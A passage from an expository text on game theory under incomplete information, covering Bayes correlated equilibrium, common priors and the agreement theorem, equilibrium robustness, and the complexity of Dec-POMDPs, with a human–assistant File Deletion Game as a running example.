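These results assume that the agents share a payoff and play an optimal joint strategy, that asking is free, that there is only one round and that the structure of the game is common knowledge. Garber and colleagues argue that an assistant that asks less can be a concern even when this raises the human's own payoff, because the payoff function may not capture everything the human cares about. The human may then want to keep the option of refusing. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

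They also consider a human who does not draw any conclusion from being asked, and allows the code whenever running it looks good given the human's observation alone. For this human, better information can lower the payoff. In their example, the human sees a number and the assistant sees a letter, with all six combinations equally likely:

| | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|
| **Number 1** | +1 | +1 |
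| **Number 2** | +2 | −3 |
| **Number 3** | −4 | −4 |

If the human sees only whether the number is 3, the human allows the code to run when it is not 3, because the average payoff in those cases is 1/4. The assistant asks when the letter is A and stops when it is B, for an expected payoff of (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2. If the human sees the exact number, the human refuses on 2, where running the code has an average payoff of −1/2. The assistant can then do no better than always ask, and the expected payoff falls to 1/3. A human who took account of the assistant's strategy of asking only when the letter is A would have allowed the code on 2.

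### Two farmers who are better off not knowing

When agents' payoffs conflict, information can hurt all of them even if they all draw the right conclusions from it. Suppose one of two farmers will harvest 100 sacks of grain and the other nothing, and each is equally likely to get the harvest. Each farmer's payoff is the square root of the number of sacks they end up with, so each prefers a certain 50 sacks to an even chance of 100 or none. They can sign a contract to share the harvest equally, but it takes effect only if both sign.

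If neither farmer observes anything, both signing is a Nash equilibrium. Each gets $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.07$, compared with 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 0 = 5 without the contract.

Now suppose farmer 1 sees who will have the harvest before deciding whether to sign. If farmer 2 might sign, farmer 1 signs after seeing that his own harvest will fail and refuses after seeing that it will be good. The contract would then take effect only when farmer 2 has all the grain, so farmer 2 refuses. In every Nash equilibrium, the farmers share nothing and each gets 5. The same happens if both farmers see the outcome, because whoever has the grain refuses to share it.

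Even farmer 1, the only one who learned anything, loses about 2.07. Farmer 1 could still sign whatever happens, just as in the proof for common payoffs, but that is no longer an equilibrium because farmer 1 would gain by refusing after a good harvest. If farmer 1 could look in secret, while farmer 2 still believed that neither had looked, $\mathrm{OBS}$ would not be common knowledge. Farmer 1 would then get (10 + 7.07)/2, or about 8.54, and farmer 2 about 3.54.

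Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, described this effect in markets. People own different amounts of goods that will be worth something only in certain states of the world, and they can trade to reduce their risk. If someone announces the true state before they trade, those who own goods that are valuable in that state become richer, and the others can no longer insure themselves. Risk-averse people would therefore pay an informed outsider to keep quiet until they had traded. An announcement after they trade does no harm. If people can also choose what to produce, they must weigh the added risk from the announcement against the better production choices it allows.

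Hirshleifer also shows how far the private and public value of information can differ. In one example, everyone has the same goods, beliefs and preferences, and an expected utility of about 9.54. If one person secretly learns the true state in advance, they can trade at the old prices and raise their expected utility to about 10.21, at the others' expense. If everyone learns it, prices adjust, nobody trades and expected utility stays at 9.54. People may therefore spend resources learning things that don't benefit them as a group.

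Information can also help agents with different payoffs, as when a traffic light lets two drivers take turns. *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) explains why information can help or hurt by describing two opposing effects. More information lets agents match their actions to more facts, which makes more outcomes possible. But each agent must also be willing to carry out its part after seeing more, which rules out some outcomes. The farmers lose because of this second effect. With common payoffs, only the first effect matters.

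### All the outcomes that extra observations could produce

A modeller may know the basic game but not everything the agents will see. For this case, Bergemann and Morris describe all the outcomes that could arise in equilibrium if the agents saw at least what $\mathrm{OBS}$ gives them. They call such an outcome a *Bayes correlated equilibrium*.

To define it, imagine a mediator who knows the world and privately recommends an action to each agent. Let $\sigma(a \mid w)$ be the probability that the mediator recommends the joint action $a$ in world $w$. The rule $\sigma$ is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if every agent is willing to obey. For each agent $i$, observation $o$, recommended action $a_i$ and alternative $a_i'$, this requires

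$$\sum_{w \,:\, \mathrm{OBS}(w,i) = o} \Pr(w) \sum_{a_{-i}} \sigma(a_i, a_{-i} \mid w)\,\bigl[\mathrm{PAY}_i(w, (a_i, a_{-i})) - \mathrm{PAY}_i(w, (a_i', a_{-i}))\bigr] \geq 0,$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions.

No actual mediator is necessary. If the agents play an equilibrium with some extra observations, we can replace each agent's extra observations with a recommendation to take the action they lead to. The agent still wants to take that action, because it was the best choice after each of the observations that led to it. Conversely, the recommendations are themselves extra observations. If there is only one world, the definition reduces to Aumann's correlated equilibrium, as in the game of Chicken with private advice.

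Bergemann and Morris illustrate the definition with a firm that decides whether to invest. The state is good or bad with equal probability. Investing pays 0.55 in the good state and −1 in the bad state, and not investing pays 0. With no information, the firm doesn't invest, because investing has an expected payoff of −0.225.

Let $p_G$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities that the firm invests in the good and bad states. The firm obeys a recommendation to invest if

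$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot p_G \cdot 0.55 - \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot p_B \geq 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p_B \leq 0.55\, p_G.$$

It then also obeys a recommendation not to invest. The possible outcomes form a triangle with three corners. At one, the firm never invests, as when it sees nothing. At another, it invests only in the good state, as when it sees the state. At the third, it always invests in the good state and invests with probability 0.55 in the bad one. To produce this last outcome, the modeller splits the bad state into two worlds:

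| World | Prior | Firm sees | Payoff for investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.5 | "invest" | 0.55 |
| Bad, with a favourable report | 0.275 | "invest" | −1 |
| Bad, with an unfavourable report | 0.225 | "don't invest" | −1 |

When the firm sees "invest", its expected gains and losses from investing are equal, so it is willing to invest. It invests with a total probability of 0.775, compared with 0.5 if it saw the state. A government that wanted as much investment as possible would therefore reveal only part of what it knew. Whatever the firm sees, it can't invest with probability 0.6 in the bad state in equilibrium, because this is outside the triangle.

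If the firm has its own information, fewer outcomes are possible. Suppose it already has a signal that is right 80% of the time. Extra observations can then raise the probability of investment in the bad state to at most 0.31, compared with 0.55 for a firm without a signal. They also cannot lower the probability of investment in the good state below about 0.44, whereas a firm without a signal might never invest. If the firm already knows the state, extra observations do not affect its decision.

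These figures assume that the mediator's recommendation can depend on the firm's own signal. In *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (2016), Bergemann and Morris discuss a similar example with a bank regulator and a depositor. If the regulator has to ask the depositor for their signal, the regulator can achieve even less, because the depositor must also be willing to answer truthfully.

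With several agents, it matters whether they see the same thing. Bergemann and Morris add a second firm and give each firm an extra payoff of $\varepsilon$ if both invest. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each firm is more willing to invest when it expects the other to do so. A government that wants as much investment as possible should show both firms the same report, and can get both to invest with probability 0.65/0.9, or about 0.72, in the bad state. If $\varepsilon = -0.05$, each firm is less willing to invest when it expects the other to do so, and private reports work better. In the bad state, the government tells one firm, chosen at random, to invest and the other not to. Each firm then invests with probability 0.5 in that state, compared with about 0.48 if both saw the same report.

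## Checking the shared prior and the shared knowledge of the game

The tuple has one prior, and Chu and Halpern assume that the whole tuple is common knowledge. These are separate assumptions. Two agents might have different priors and know exactly how they differ, or have the same prior without knowing it. Not every step of an analysis needs both:

| Step | Whose prior it uses | What the agents must know about the tuple |
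|---|---|---|
| A designer picks the best joint strategy and programs the agents with it | The designer's | Nothing |
| An agent works out its best reply to known strategies | Its own | The tuple, but not what the others know about it |
| The agents in a common-payoff game agree on which joint strategy is best | One for all | The tuple |
| The agents work out what to expect of each other, as in the electronic mail game | Each agent's own | One more level of "knows that" for each step of the argument |

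### The case for one prior

Harsanyi used a single prior because he thought differences in belief should come from differences in information. Aumann defended this view in 1987 by contrasting probabilities with tastes. Tastes are personal, and it makes no sense to ask an expert what one's tastes should be. But people do ask experts about probabilities, and they criticize each other for wishful thinking. Aumann sees no rational basis for people to hold different probabilities if they have always had exactly the same information.

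He also argues that separate priors allow strange results. In the game below, agent 2 loses whatever agent 1 gets, and the table shows agent 1's payoffs:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Middle** | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| **Bottom** | −2 | −9 | 9 |

Top guarantees agent 1 at least 1, and left guarantees that agent 2 loses no more than 1, so one would expect them to play top and left. Now suppose that agent 1 privately receives the advice "middle" or "bottom" and agent 2 receives "centre" or "right". This makes four worlds. Agent 1 assigns probability 1/3 to each of the two worlds where following the advice gives it a payoff of 9, and 1/6 to each of the other two. Agent 2 assigns 1/6 to each of the first two worlds and 1/3 to each of the others.

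When agent 1 sees "middle", it believes there is a 2/3 probability that agent 2 saw "centre". The expected payoff of middle is then 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 9 = 3, against 2 for top and −3 for bottom. Agent 2's calculation is symmetric. Both follow the advice and both expect 3, although their payoffs always add up to zero.

Hanson (2001) argues in *Why Common Priors* that two agents must have the same prior if both believe that whatever process gave them their priors was just as likely to have given each of them the other's.

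### Agreeing to disagree

Aumann builds on Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, which does not require people to share the same prior. *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium* (2015) quotes Savage's view that two reasonable people with the same evidence may have different degrees of confidence in the same proposition. The *Note* also reports that Morris, in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995), sees little sense in allowing beliefs to be personal and then requiring them to be equal.

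Morris also presents what he calls perhaps the most compelling argument against a shared prior, that it would make public disagreement impossible. People who seem rational do disagree in public, so the assumption must miss something important about the world.

The argument relies on a theorem Aumann published in 1976. If two agents share a prior, and it is common knowledge that agent 1 gives event $E$ probability $q_1$ and agent 2 gives it probability $q_2$, then $q_1 = q_2$.

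To prove this, let $M$ be the set of worlds reachable from the actual one. By the test for common knowledge, agent 1 gives $E$ probability $q_1$ at every world in $M$. So $\Pr(E \cap C) = q_1 \Pr(C)$ for each of agent 1's observation cells $C$ inside $M$. These cells cover $M$ exactly, so adding up the equations gives

$$\Pr(E \cap M) = q_1 \Pr(M).$$

The same argument for agent 2 gives $\Pr(E \cap M) = q_2 \Pr(M)$, so $q_1 = q_2$ if $\Pr(M) > 0$. *Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs* (2012) includes this condition in its definition of a shared prior, because the theorem can fail without it.

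If the agents have separate priors, the same proof gives $q_1 = \Pr_1(E \mid M)$ and $q_2 = \Pr_2(E \mid M)$. So if their priors differ only slightly within $M$, they can knowingly disagree only slightly. This supports *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, which rejects the claim that anything can happen once priors differ.

It is not enough for each agent to know the other's probability. Take four equally likely worlds and let $E$ = {1, 4}. Agent 1's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and agent 2's are {1, 2, 3} and {4}. In world 1, agent 1 gives $E$ probability 1/2, agent 2 gives it 1/3, and each knows the other's probability. But agent 2 can't rule out world 3. In world 3, agent 1 can't rule out world 4, where agent 2 would give $E$ probability 1, so agent 1 would not know agent 2's probability.

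If the agents announce their probabilities in turn, the difference disappears. When agent 2 says "1/3", everyone learns that the world is not 4. If the world were 3, agent 1 would now give $E$ probability 0, so agent 1 reveals that the world is 1 or 2 by repeating "1/2". Agent 2 then changes to 1/2.

### Sharing a prior without knowing it

Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, objects that Aumann's proof needs the prior to be common knowledge as well as shared. The usual argument for a shared prior is that rational agents with the same evidence have the same beliefs, but this doesn't imply that they know each other's priors.

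We can see the difference if we split world 4 of the four-world example into 4a, which belongs to $E$, and 4b, which doesn't. The shared prior gives 4a probability 2/6 and each of the other four worlds 1/6. Agent 1's cells are now {1, 2} and {3, 4a, 4b}, and it gives $E$ probability 1/2 in both. Agent 2's cells are {1, 2, 3} and {4a, 4b}. Under the shared prior, it would give $E$ probability 1/3 in the first and 2/3 in the second. But if agent 2 has a different prior in worlds 4a and 4b, one that makes 4b twice as likely as 4a, it gives $E$ probability 1/3 in both cells.

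It is now common knowledge that agent 1's probability is 1/2 and agent 2's is 1/3. In world 1 both agents have the same prior, and each knows that the other has it. But agent 2 doesn't know that agent 1 knows this, so the agents can knowingly disagree.

People can know each other's opinions and still disagree. Lederman's examples are scientists who have debated for decades and jurors at the end of a long trial. Such people do not fit the possible-worlds form. Their priors may differ, or they may share a prior without this being common knowledge. They may also fail to update their beliefs as the model assumes, or doubt that the others do.

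### Is there a time before anyone has observed anything?

Poker players have the same information before the deal. Two firms that are unsure of each other's costs may never have had the same information. For them, the worlds other than the actual one are only a way of writing down what the firms believe about each other. Gul (1998) criticized Aumann's approach on such grounds in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*. In a 1996 draft, Gul wrote that without a real prior stage "we do not know what it is that we would be accepting" by accepting a shared prior.

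Aumann replied in 1998. Lederman quotes that paper's principle that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only". But Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, still considers Aumann's defence purely formal.

Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption under Incomplete Information*, who quote Gul's draft, give the assumption a meaning that needs no prior stage. They start from Gul's own example. Agent 1 knows whether it is raining. Agent 2 doesn't, and gives rain a probability of either 0.4 or 0.5. Agent 1 considers these two numbers equally likely, whatever the weather, and all of this is common knowledge. There are four worlds:

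| | Agent 2 gives rain 0.4 | Agent 2 gives rain 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Rain** | $a$ | $b$ |
| **No rain** | $c$ | $d$ |

Agent 1 sees the row and agent 2 sees the column. Bonanno's textbook explains how to look for a shared prior by solving a system of equations. Agent 1's beliefs require $\Pr(a) = \Pr(b)$ and $\Pr(c) = \Pr(d)$. Agent 2's beliefs in the second column require $\Pr(b) = \Pr(d)$, which makes all four equal. But agent 2's beliefs in the first column require $\Pr(a)$ to be two thirds of $\Pr(c)$, so there is no shared prior.

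A bet reveals this, but the agreement theorem doesn't, because the only event for which both agents' probabilities are common knowledge is the set of all four worlds. Suppose a ticket pays 0 in $a$, 22 in $b$, 20 in $c$ and 2 in $d$. Agent 1 values the ticket at 11 whichever row it sees. Agent 2 values it at 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 20 = 12 in the first column and 0.5 × 22 + 0.5 × 2 = 12 in the second. If agent 1 sells the ticket to agent 2 for 11.5, each expects to gain 0.5 in every world.

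If the agents share a prior, their present beliefs leave no room for such a bet. Whatever one agent wins, the other loses, so their expected gains under the prior add up to zero and can't both be positive. Conversely, if there are finitely many worlds and no bet gives every agent an expected gain in every world, some shared prior fits the agents' beliefs. Bonanno and Nehring connect this result to a 1994 paper by Morris.

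It must be common knowledge that the agents welcome the bet, and common knowledge involves infinitely many levels of belief. Any finite number of these levels is consistent with some model with a shared prior, provided that the agents' own priors assign zero probability to the same worlds.

### Separate priors in the File Deletion Game

Suppose the human in the File Deletion Game gives each world probability 1/4, as before, but the assistant thinks that 90% of code is legacy, whatever the version. The assistant's prior is then 0.45 for each world with legacy code and 0.05 for each world with modern code. Both agents still receive the same payoff in every world.

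| Assistant's strategy | Human allows on | Human expects | Assistant expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run legacy, ask about modern | 2.0 only | 1.75 | 1.15 |
| Ask about legacy, stop with modern | 1.0 only | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| Ask about legacy, stop with modern | 2.0 only | −0.25 | −0.45 |

The first joint strategy is best according to the human's prior, and no joint strategy is better than the second according to the assistant's. Both are Nash equilibria. If each agent plays its part in the one it prefers, the result is the third row, which both consider worse than never running any code. So agents can disagree on a plan even if their payoffs are equal in every world. A designer who programs both agents avoids the problem, but has to decide which prior to use.

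This disagreement exists only before the agents make their observations. Whether it has legacy or modern code, the assistant assigns probability 1/2 to each version, as it would have with the human's prior. An agent's best action depends only on its probabilities after its observation, so the equilibria are the same as with the shared prior. The agents rank these equilibria differently only if they compare whole strategies before observing anything.

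### AI systems with different developers

A 2020 forum post, *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, argues that AI systems built by different developers will not have the same priors by default. Such a system's beliefs may be some complicated property of a neural network. Another agent's private knowledge is also especially hard to learn from observation, so several priors may be reasonable.

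In the post's example, a Threatener threatens a Target that doesn't know whether the Threatener can commit to carrying out the threat. If the Target would lose 4 by giving in and 10 if the threat were carried out, it gives in when it thinks the chance of a real commitment is above 0.4. A Threatener that can commit does so only if it expects the Target to give in.

If both know that the Target's probability is 0.6, the Target gives in. If both know that it is 0.2, the Threatener makes no threat. But if the Threatener thinks the Target's probability is 0.6 when it is 0.2, the Threatener commits itself, the Target refuses, and the Threatener carries out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both. Separate priors lead to this outcome only if the Threatener is also wrong about the Target's prior.

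The post suggests that developers could agree in advance on how their systems should form probabilities in high-stakes situations, for example by choosing the probability that best fits the data both have seen. Averaging the probabilities that the systems report would not work, because the Target would gain by reporting a low number. One commenter objected that developers who can coordinate this well could simply make sure that their systems know who their partner is and how it reasons. The commenter preferred to describe the problem as not knowing one's partner, without mentioning priors.

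### Folding ignorance of the rules into the worlds

In the optimal joint strategy of the File Deletion Game, the human refuses on version 1.0 because the assistant asks only when the code is modern. To infer this, the human must know that the assistant sees the type of code. The assistant asks about modern code because it expects a refusal on version 1.0, so it must know that the human sees the version and understands what a question means. The assistant must therefore also know that the human knows what the assistant sees, and so on.

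Aumann answers that agents can't be uncertain about each other's observation functions if the worlds are complete. If agent 1 doesn't know what agent 2 can tell apart in some world, the description of that world is incomplete, and the modeller should split the world into several. The same goes for priors. Aumann calls this a tautology rather than an assumption, because it only concerns how to write the model down. It doesn't imply that the agents have the same prior.

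Suppose the assistant's code reader works with probability 0.8, and the human can't tell whether it is working. Each of the four worlds splits in two, and the assistant now has a third possible observation, "reader down". The best joint strategy stays the same, except that the assistant also asks when the reader is down. In that case the human in effect decides alone, for an expected payoff of 1, so the total is 0.8 × 1.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.6. The human's strategy hasn't changed, so in this game it doesn't matter that the human is unsure what the assistant sees.

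According to Pacuit and Roy, Harsanyi argued that all uncertainty about a game's structure can be turned into uncertainty about payoffs, and Stuart and Hu proved a formal version in 2002.

The number 0.8 is now part of the tuple, so it is common knowledge. If the assistant is unsure what probability the human gives to a working reader, the modeller has to split the worlds again, and then again for the next level of doubt. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir (1985) and Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel (1993) showed that this process has a well-defined limit.

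An infinite list of probability distributions can describe an agent's beliefs. The first entry is a distribution over the basic facts, such as the payoffs. The second is a joint distribution over the facts and the other agents' first entries, the third also covers their second entries, and so on. The list must be coherent, meaning that each entry agrees with the earlier ones about everything they both cover. A coherent list determines a single probability distribution over the facts and the other agents' complete lists. If it is also common knowledge that everyone's list is coherent, the lists fully describe what the agents believe about the facts and each other's beliefs. A world can then consist of the facts and one list for each agent, with each agent observing its own list.

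The result has three limits. The set of worlds may have to be infinite, as Bonanno and Nehring note. The agents' beliefs need not fit a shared prior, as Gul's example shows. The lists also leave out signals like the traffic light at the crossing, because a driver who sees green has the same beliefs about the payoffs and the other driver's beliefs as one who sees red.

### False certainty

An agent in the possible-worlds form never "knows" anything false, but if it has its own prior, it can be certain of something false. In one of Bonanno and Nehring's examples, agent 1 is sure that Harsanyi's name is spelled "Harsaniy" and that this is common belief, while agent 2 knows the correct spelling. The example has two worlds, one for each spelling. Agent 1 can't tell them apart and gives probability 1 to the wrong one.

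A shared prior fits these beliefs in a weak sense. A prior that gives the wrong spelling probability 1 produces agent 1's beliefs, and also agent 2's beliefs in the world with that spelling. It gives the actual world probability 0, and updating on an event with probability 0 is undefined, so the prior doesn't conflict with what agent 2 believes in the actual world.

*Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior* (2025) shows that requiring a shared prior to give every type of every agent positive probability calls for a stricter test. This test also forbids bets that no agent ever expects to lose and that some agent in some world expects to win. The spelling example fails it because agent 1, certain that it will never have to pay, would agree to pay agent 2 any amount if the correct spelling is "Harsanyi".

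Errors in reasoning can also look like a different prior. Brandenburger, Dekel and Geanakoplos studied agents who take information at face value, without asking what they would have learned in other circumstances. They found that allowing such errors in a model is equivalent to letting the agents' priors differ. Suppose a contestant in the Monty Hall puzzle gives each closed door probability 1/2, whichever door the host opens. Someone who reasoned correctly from a wrong prior that gives 1/4 to each of the four worlds would have the same beliefs.

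### Possibilities nobody has told the agent about

Suppose the human in the File Deletion Game has never heard of modern code. The human's picture of the game has two worlds, one for each version, and the code is always legacy. The human therefore allows on 1.0 and refuses on 2.0. If the assistant plays its part in the optimal joint strategy, it runs legacy code and asks only about modern code. The human then allows modern code exactly where it crashes the computer, and the expected payoff is (3 − 5 − 1 + 0)/4 = −3/4. An assistant that knew what the human was missing could ask about legacy code and stop with modern code, for an expected payoff of 3/4.

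If a human has never thought of modern code, the modeller can get the same action for a single choice by giving the human a separate prior with zero probability for modern code. But a human with that prior has considered modern code and ruled it out, while a human who has never thought of it might start to consider it after seeing the words "modern code" in a question. Splitting worlds doesn't help, because everyone in the model knows all the worlds.

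Halpern and Leandro Rêgo (2006) therefore use several games at once. One is the game as the modeller sees it, and the others are the games that agents may think they are playing. For each point in each game, a function gives the game that the agent moving there thinks is being played. Earlier work on "hypergames" also gives each agent its own model of the game.

### When the description is slightly wrong

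If one designer programs all the agents, small errors in the prior cause only small losses. Suppose the true and assumed priors differ by at most $\delta$ in the probability of any event. The expected payoff of any fixed joint strategy then changes by at most $\delta$ times the difference between the largest and smallest payoffs. A strategy that is optimal under the assumed prior can therefore fall short of the true optimum by at most twice that amount. Payoffs in the File Deletion Game range from −5 to 5, so an error of $\delta = 0.01$ lowers the expected payoff by at most 0.2.

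Agents who choose their own strategies have no such guarantee. In the electronic mail game, when there is an opportunity, playing safe gives 0, and the risky action gives 2 if both agents take it and −4 otherwise. If it is common knowledge that there is an opportunity, it is an equilibrium for both agents to play safe, and also for both to take the risk.

We now add a small doubt about the payoffs. The worlds are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and world $k$ has probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^k$. The payoffs are the same as before, except that in world 0 the risky action always gives agent 1 a payoff of −4. The agents' observation cells are those of the electronic mail game, so agent 1 recognizes world 0 and agent 2 can't tell it from world 1.

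Agent 1 plays safe in world 0. When agent 2 can't rule out world 0, it gives that world a probability of more than 1/2, so it expects less than 1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × 4 = −1 from the risky action and also plays safe. Repeating the argument for higher worlds shows that both agents always play safe, even though the payoffs are the original ones with probability $1 - \varepsilon$.

Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris (1997) call an equilibrium *robust* if every game close enough to the original has an equilibrium with nearly the same behaviour. The equilibrium in which both agents take the risk is not robust. Morris and Ui (2026), in *Incomplete Information Robustness*, review conditions under which an equilibrium is robust. One condition uses a *potential function*, which assigns a number to each joint action. Whenever one agent alone changes its action, this number changes by the same amount as that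 agent's payoff. If exactly one Nash equilibrium maximizes the potential, that equilibrium is robust.

In the example, the potential is 4 if both players play safe, 2 if both take the risk and 0 otherwise, so both playing safe is robust. In a common-payoff game, the payoff itself is a potential, so if the game has one world and a single best joint action, that joint action is robust. In Osborne's game with actions B and C, the robust joint action is for both players to choose C.

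With a hidden state, the ordinary equilibria can fail to be robust even when the agents have a common payoff. In Morris and Ui's main example, two agents each choose $\alpha$ or $\beta$. In one state both get 1 if their actions match, and in the other both get 1 if their actions differ. Otherwise both get 0. The states are equally likely and neither agent observes anything, so every joint strategy has an expected payoff of 1/2.

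Morris and Ui then construct a nearby game, again with worlds 0, 1, 2 and so on and the cells of the electronic mail game. In world 0, which has a small probability, agent 1 prefers $\alpha$ whatever agent 2 does, and agent 2 prefers not to match. In odd-numbered worlds the agents should match, and in the other even-numbered worlds they should differ. Reasoning upwards from world 0 leads to a single equilibrium, whose actions repeat every four worlds:

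| World | The agents should | Agent 1 plays | Agent 2 plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | match | $\beta$ | $\beta$ |
| 2 | differ | $\beta$ | $\alpha$ |
| 3 | match | $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ |
| 4 | differ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ |

The agents succeed in every world from 1 on, so their expected payoff is close to 1. Yet each still considers the two states about equally likely, as in the original model. Each agent's observation reveals almost nothing about the state, although the two observations together determine it.

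Morris and Ui therefore look for robust outcomes among those that could arise if the agents received extra signals of this kind, which individually tell them nothing new about the state or the others' observations. They prove that in a game with a potential function, the ones among these outcomes with the highest expected potential form a robust set. In the example, this is the outcome in which the agents always succeed. An equilibrium without extra signals is robust if it alone maximizes the expected potential among such equilibria and the game is supermodular, meaning roughly that an agent gains more from choosing a higher action when the others choose higher ones too.

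## Extending the description to several moves

In possible-worlds form, $\mathrm{OBS}(w, i)$ depends on the world but not on anyone's actions, so the form covers games in which each agent moves once, without first seeing another's choice. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes a rescue that only just meets these conditions.

Two rescuers are looking for a victim, who is equally likely to be behind the left door or the right door. Each rescuer gets a private signal about which door it is. Each signal is correct 80% of the time, and the signals' errors are independent. Each rescuer then enters a door. They share a payoff of 10 if both enter the victim's door, −10 if both enter the wrong door and −20 if they split up. There are eight worlds, one for each combination of the victim's door and the two signals.

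If both rescuers follow their signals, they get 0.64 × 10 − 0.04 × 10 − 0.32 × 20 = −0.4. They do better to ignore the signals and always enter the same door, for an expected payoff of 0, and no joint strategy does better than that. (If splitting up cost only 2, it would be best to follow the signals, for an expected payoff of 5.36.)

Suppose rescuer 2 can watch which door rescuer 1 enters. If rescuer 1 follows the signal and rescuer 2 follows rescuer 1, they never split up, and their expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. Even a planner who saw both signals could not do better. But what rescuer 2 sees depends on what rescuer 1 does, and $\mathrm{OBS}(w, i)$ can't express this because it depends only on the world and the player. The modeller can fold rescuer 2's reaction into a single action, let the world change between moves, or make observations depend on actions directly.

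### Treating a plan as one action

As in Matching Pennies with a visible coin, rescuer 2's actions can be plans: always left, always right, the same door as rescuer 1, or the other door. The worlds, the prior and the observation function do not change.

This works well for a single reaction, but the number of plans grows very fast with the number of rounds. Suppose two agents play Matching Pennies several times and see both coins after each round. A plan for two rounds includes one choice for the first round and two for the second, one for each coin the opponent might have shown. That makes three choices between heads and tails, or 2³ = 8 plans. A third round adds four more choices, one for each sequence of two coins the opponent might have shown.

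| Rounds | Endpoints of the game tree | Plans for each agent | Pairs of plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 64 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 256 | 32,768 | about 1.07 billion |

In general, an agent that acts $T$ times and makes one of $|O_i| > 1$ observations between actions has

$$|A_i|^{(|O_i|^T - 1)/(|O_i| - 1)}$$

plans. The exponent itself grows exponentially with the number of steps.

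Plans also hide the order of moves, which can matter for judging an equilibrium. Suppose agent 1 offers agent 2 either 5 or 1 of 10 coins, and agent 2 sees the offer and accepts or rejects it. If agent 2 rejects, both get nothing. The agents are in a Nash equilibrium if agent 1 offers 5 and agent 2 plans to accept 5 and reject 1. But the threat to reject 1 is empty, because agent 2 would gain by accepting that offer if it received it. Stricter solution concepts, such as sequential equilibrium, exclude empty threats by also requiring good play at points that the agents never reach. *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* (Halpern and Pass, 2016) discusses sequential equilibrium. To apply such concepts, the modeller needs to know what an agent would face at each point.

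### Letting the world change

If the agents act many times, it is usually better to describe one step and the rules for getting to the next. A *partially observable stochastic game* does this. Garrido-Merchán's definition extends the possible-worlds form part by part:

| One move each | Several moves |
|---|---|
| worlds $W$ | states $S$; the current state can change at every step |
| actions $A_i$ | the same |
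| observations $O_i$ | the same, but the agent makes a new one at every step |
| prior $\Pr$ | a probability distribution over the initial state |
| no counterpart | $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that the joint action $a$ leads from state $s$ to $s'$ |
| $\mathrm{OBS}(w, i)$ | $Z(o \mid s', a)$, the probability that the agents make the list of observations $o$ after $a$ leads to $s'$ |
| $\mathrm{PAY}(w, a)$ | a reward for each agent at each step; an agent's payoff is the sum |
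| no counterpart | a last step, or a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight |
| strategy: from an observation to an action | strategy: from everything the agent has seen and done so far to an action |

Since $Z$ depends on the actions, an agent can see what another has done. In the rescue, the state records where the victim is and which door rescuer 1 has entered. Rescuer 2 waits during the first step, sees which door rescuer 1 chose, and moves in the second step.

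If all agents always receive the same reward, the game is a *decentralized partially observable Markov decision process* (Dec-POMDP). Garrido-Merchán calls this a definitional identity, because a Dec-POMDP and a common-payoff partially observable stochastic game are the same tuple under two names. People who plan for teams of robots or sensors use the first name and look for the optimal joint strategy, while game theorists use the second and look for equilibria. With only one agent, the model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), and if that agent always sees the state, it is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP).

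### Why several moves are harder than one

For two agents who share a payoff and move once, finding the best joint strategy is NP-complete. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) considers Dec-POMDPs with fewer steps than states. It proves that, even with two agents, it is NEXP-complete to decide whether some joint strategy has an expected total payoff of at least a given number.

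In NEXP, as in NP, every "yes" answer has a proof that an algorithm can check, but the check may take exponential time. Here the proof is a joint strategy, which can be exponentially long because it needs an entry for every sequence of observations. An agent that acts ten times, with two possible observations between actions, needs 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 entries.

A NEXP-complete problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, because P and NEXP are provably different, whereas an NP-complete problem would have one if P equaled NP. If NEXP is also larger than EXP, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time, then solving a NEXP-complete problem takes more than exponential time in the worst case.

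With one agent, the problem is much easier. Under the same limit on the number of steps, it is P-complete for an MDP, so a polynomial-time algorithm exists. For a POMDP it is PSPACE-complete, so polynomial memory is enough, though the time may be exponential.

The proof by Bernstein and colleagues uses a tiling problem, which is to decide whether a square board can be covered with given types of tile so that all neighbours fit together. The input gives the length of the board's side in binary, so 20 digits can describe a board of about a trillion squares. In the corresponding Dec-POMDP, chance picks two squares and tells each agent the address of one of them, one digit at a time. Each agent then names a tile for its square. If the squares are the same, the tiles must match, and if they are neighbours, the tiles must fit together. The agents can be sure to avoid a penalty only if both answer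 from the same correct tiling. Chu and Halpern's game similarly tests one truth assignment by questioning two agents separately.

Storing both addresses would require exponentially many states, so the state stores only one digit of each. After naming their tiles, the agents have to repeat their addresses, and they lose if a stored digit doesn't match. Since they don't know which digits are stored, they have to repeat the whole address correctly. As they do, the process checks whether the squares are the same or neighbours.

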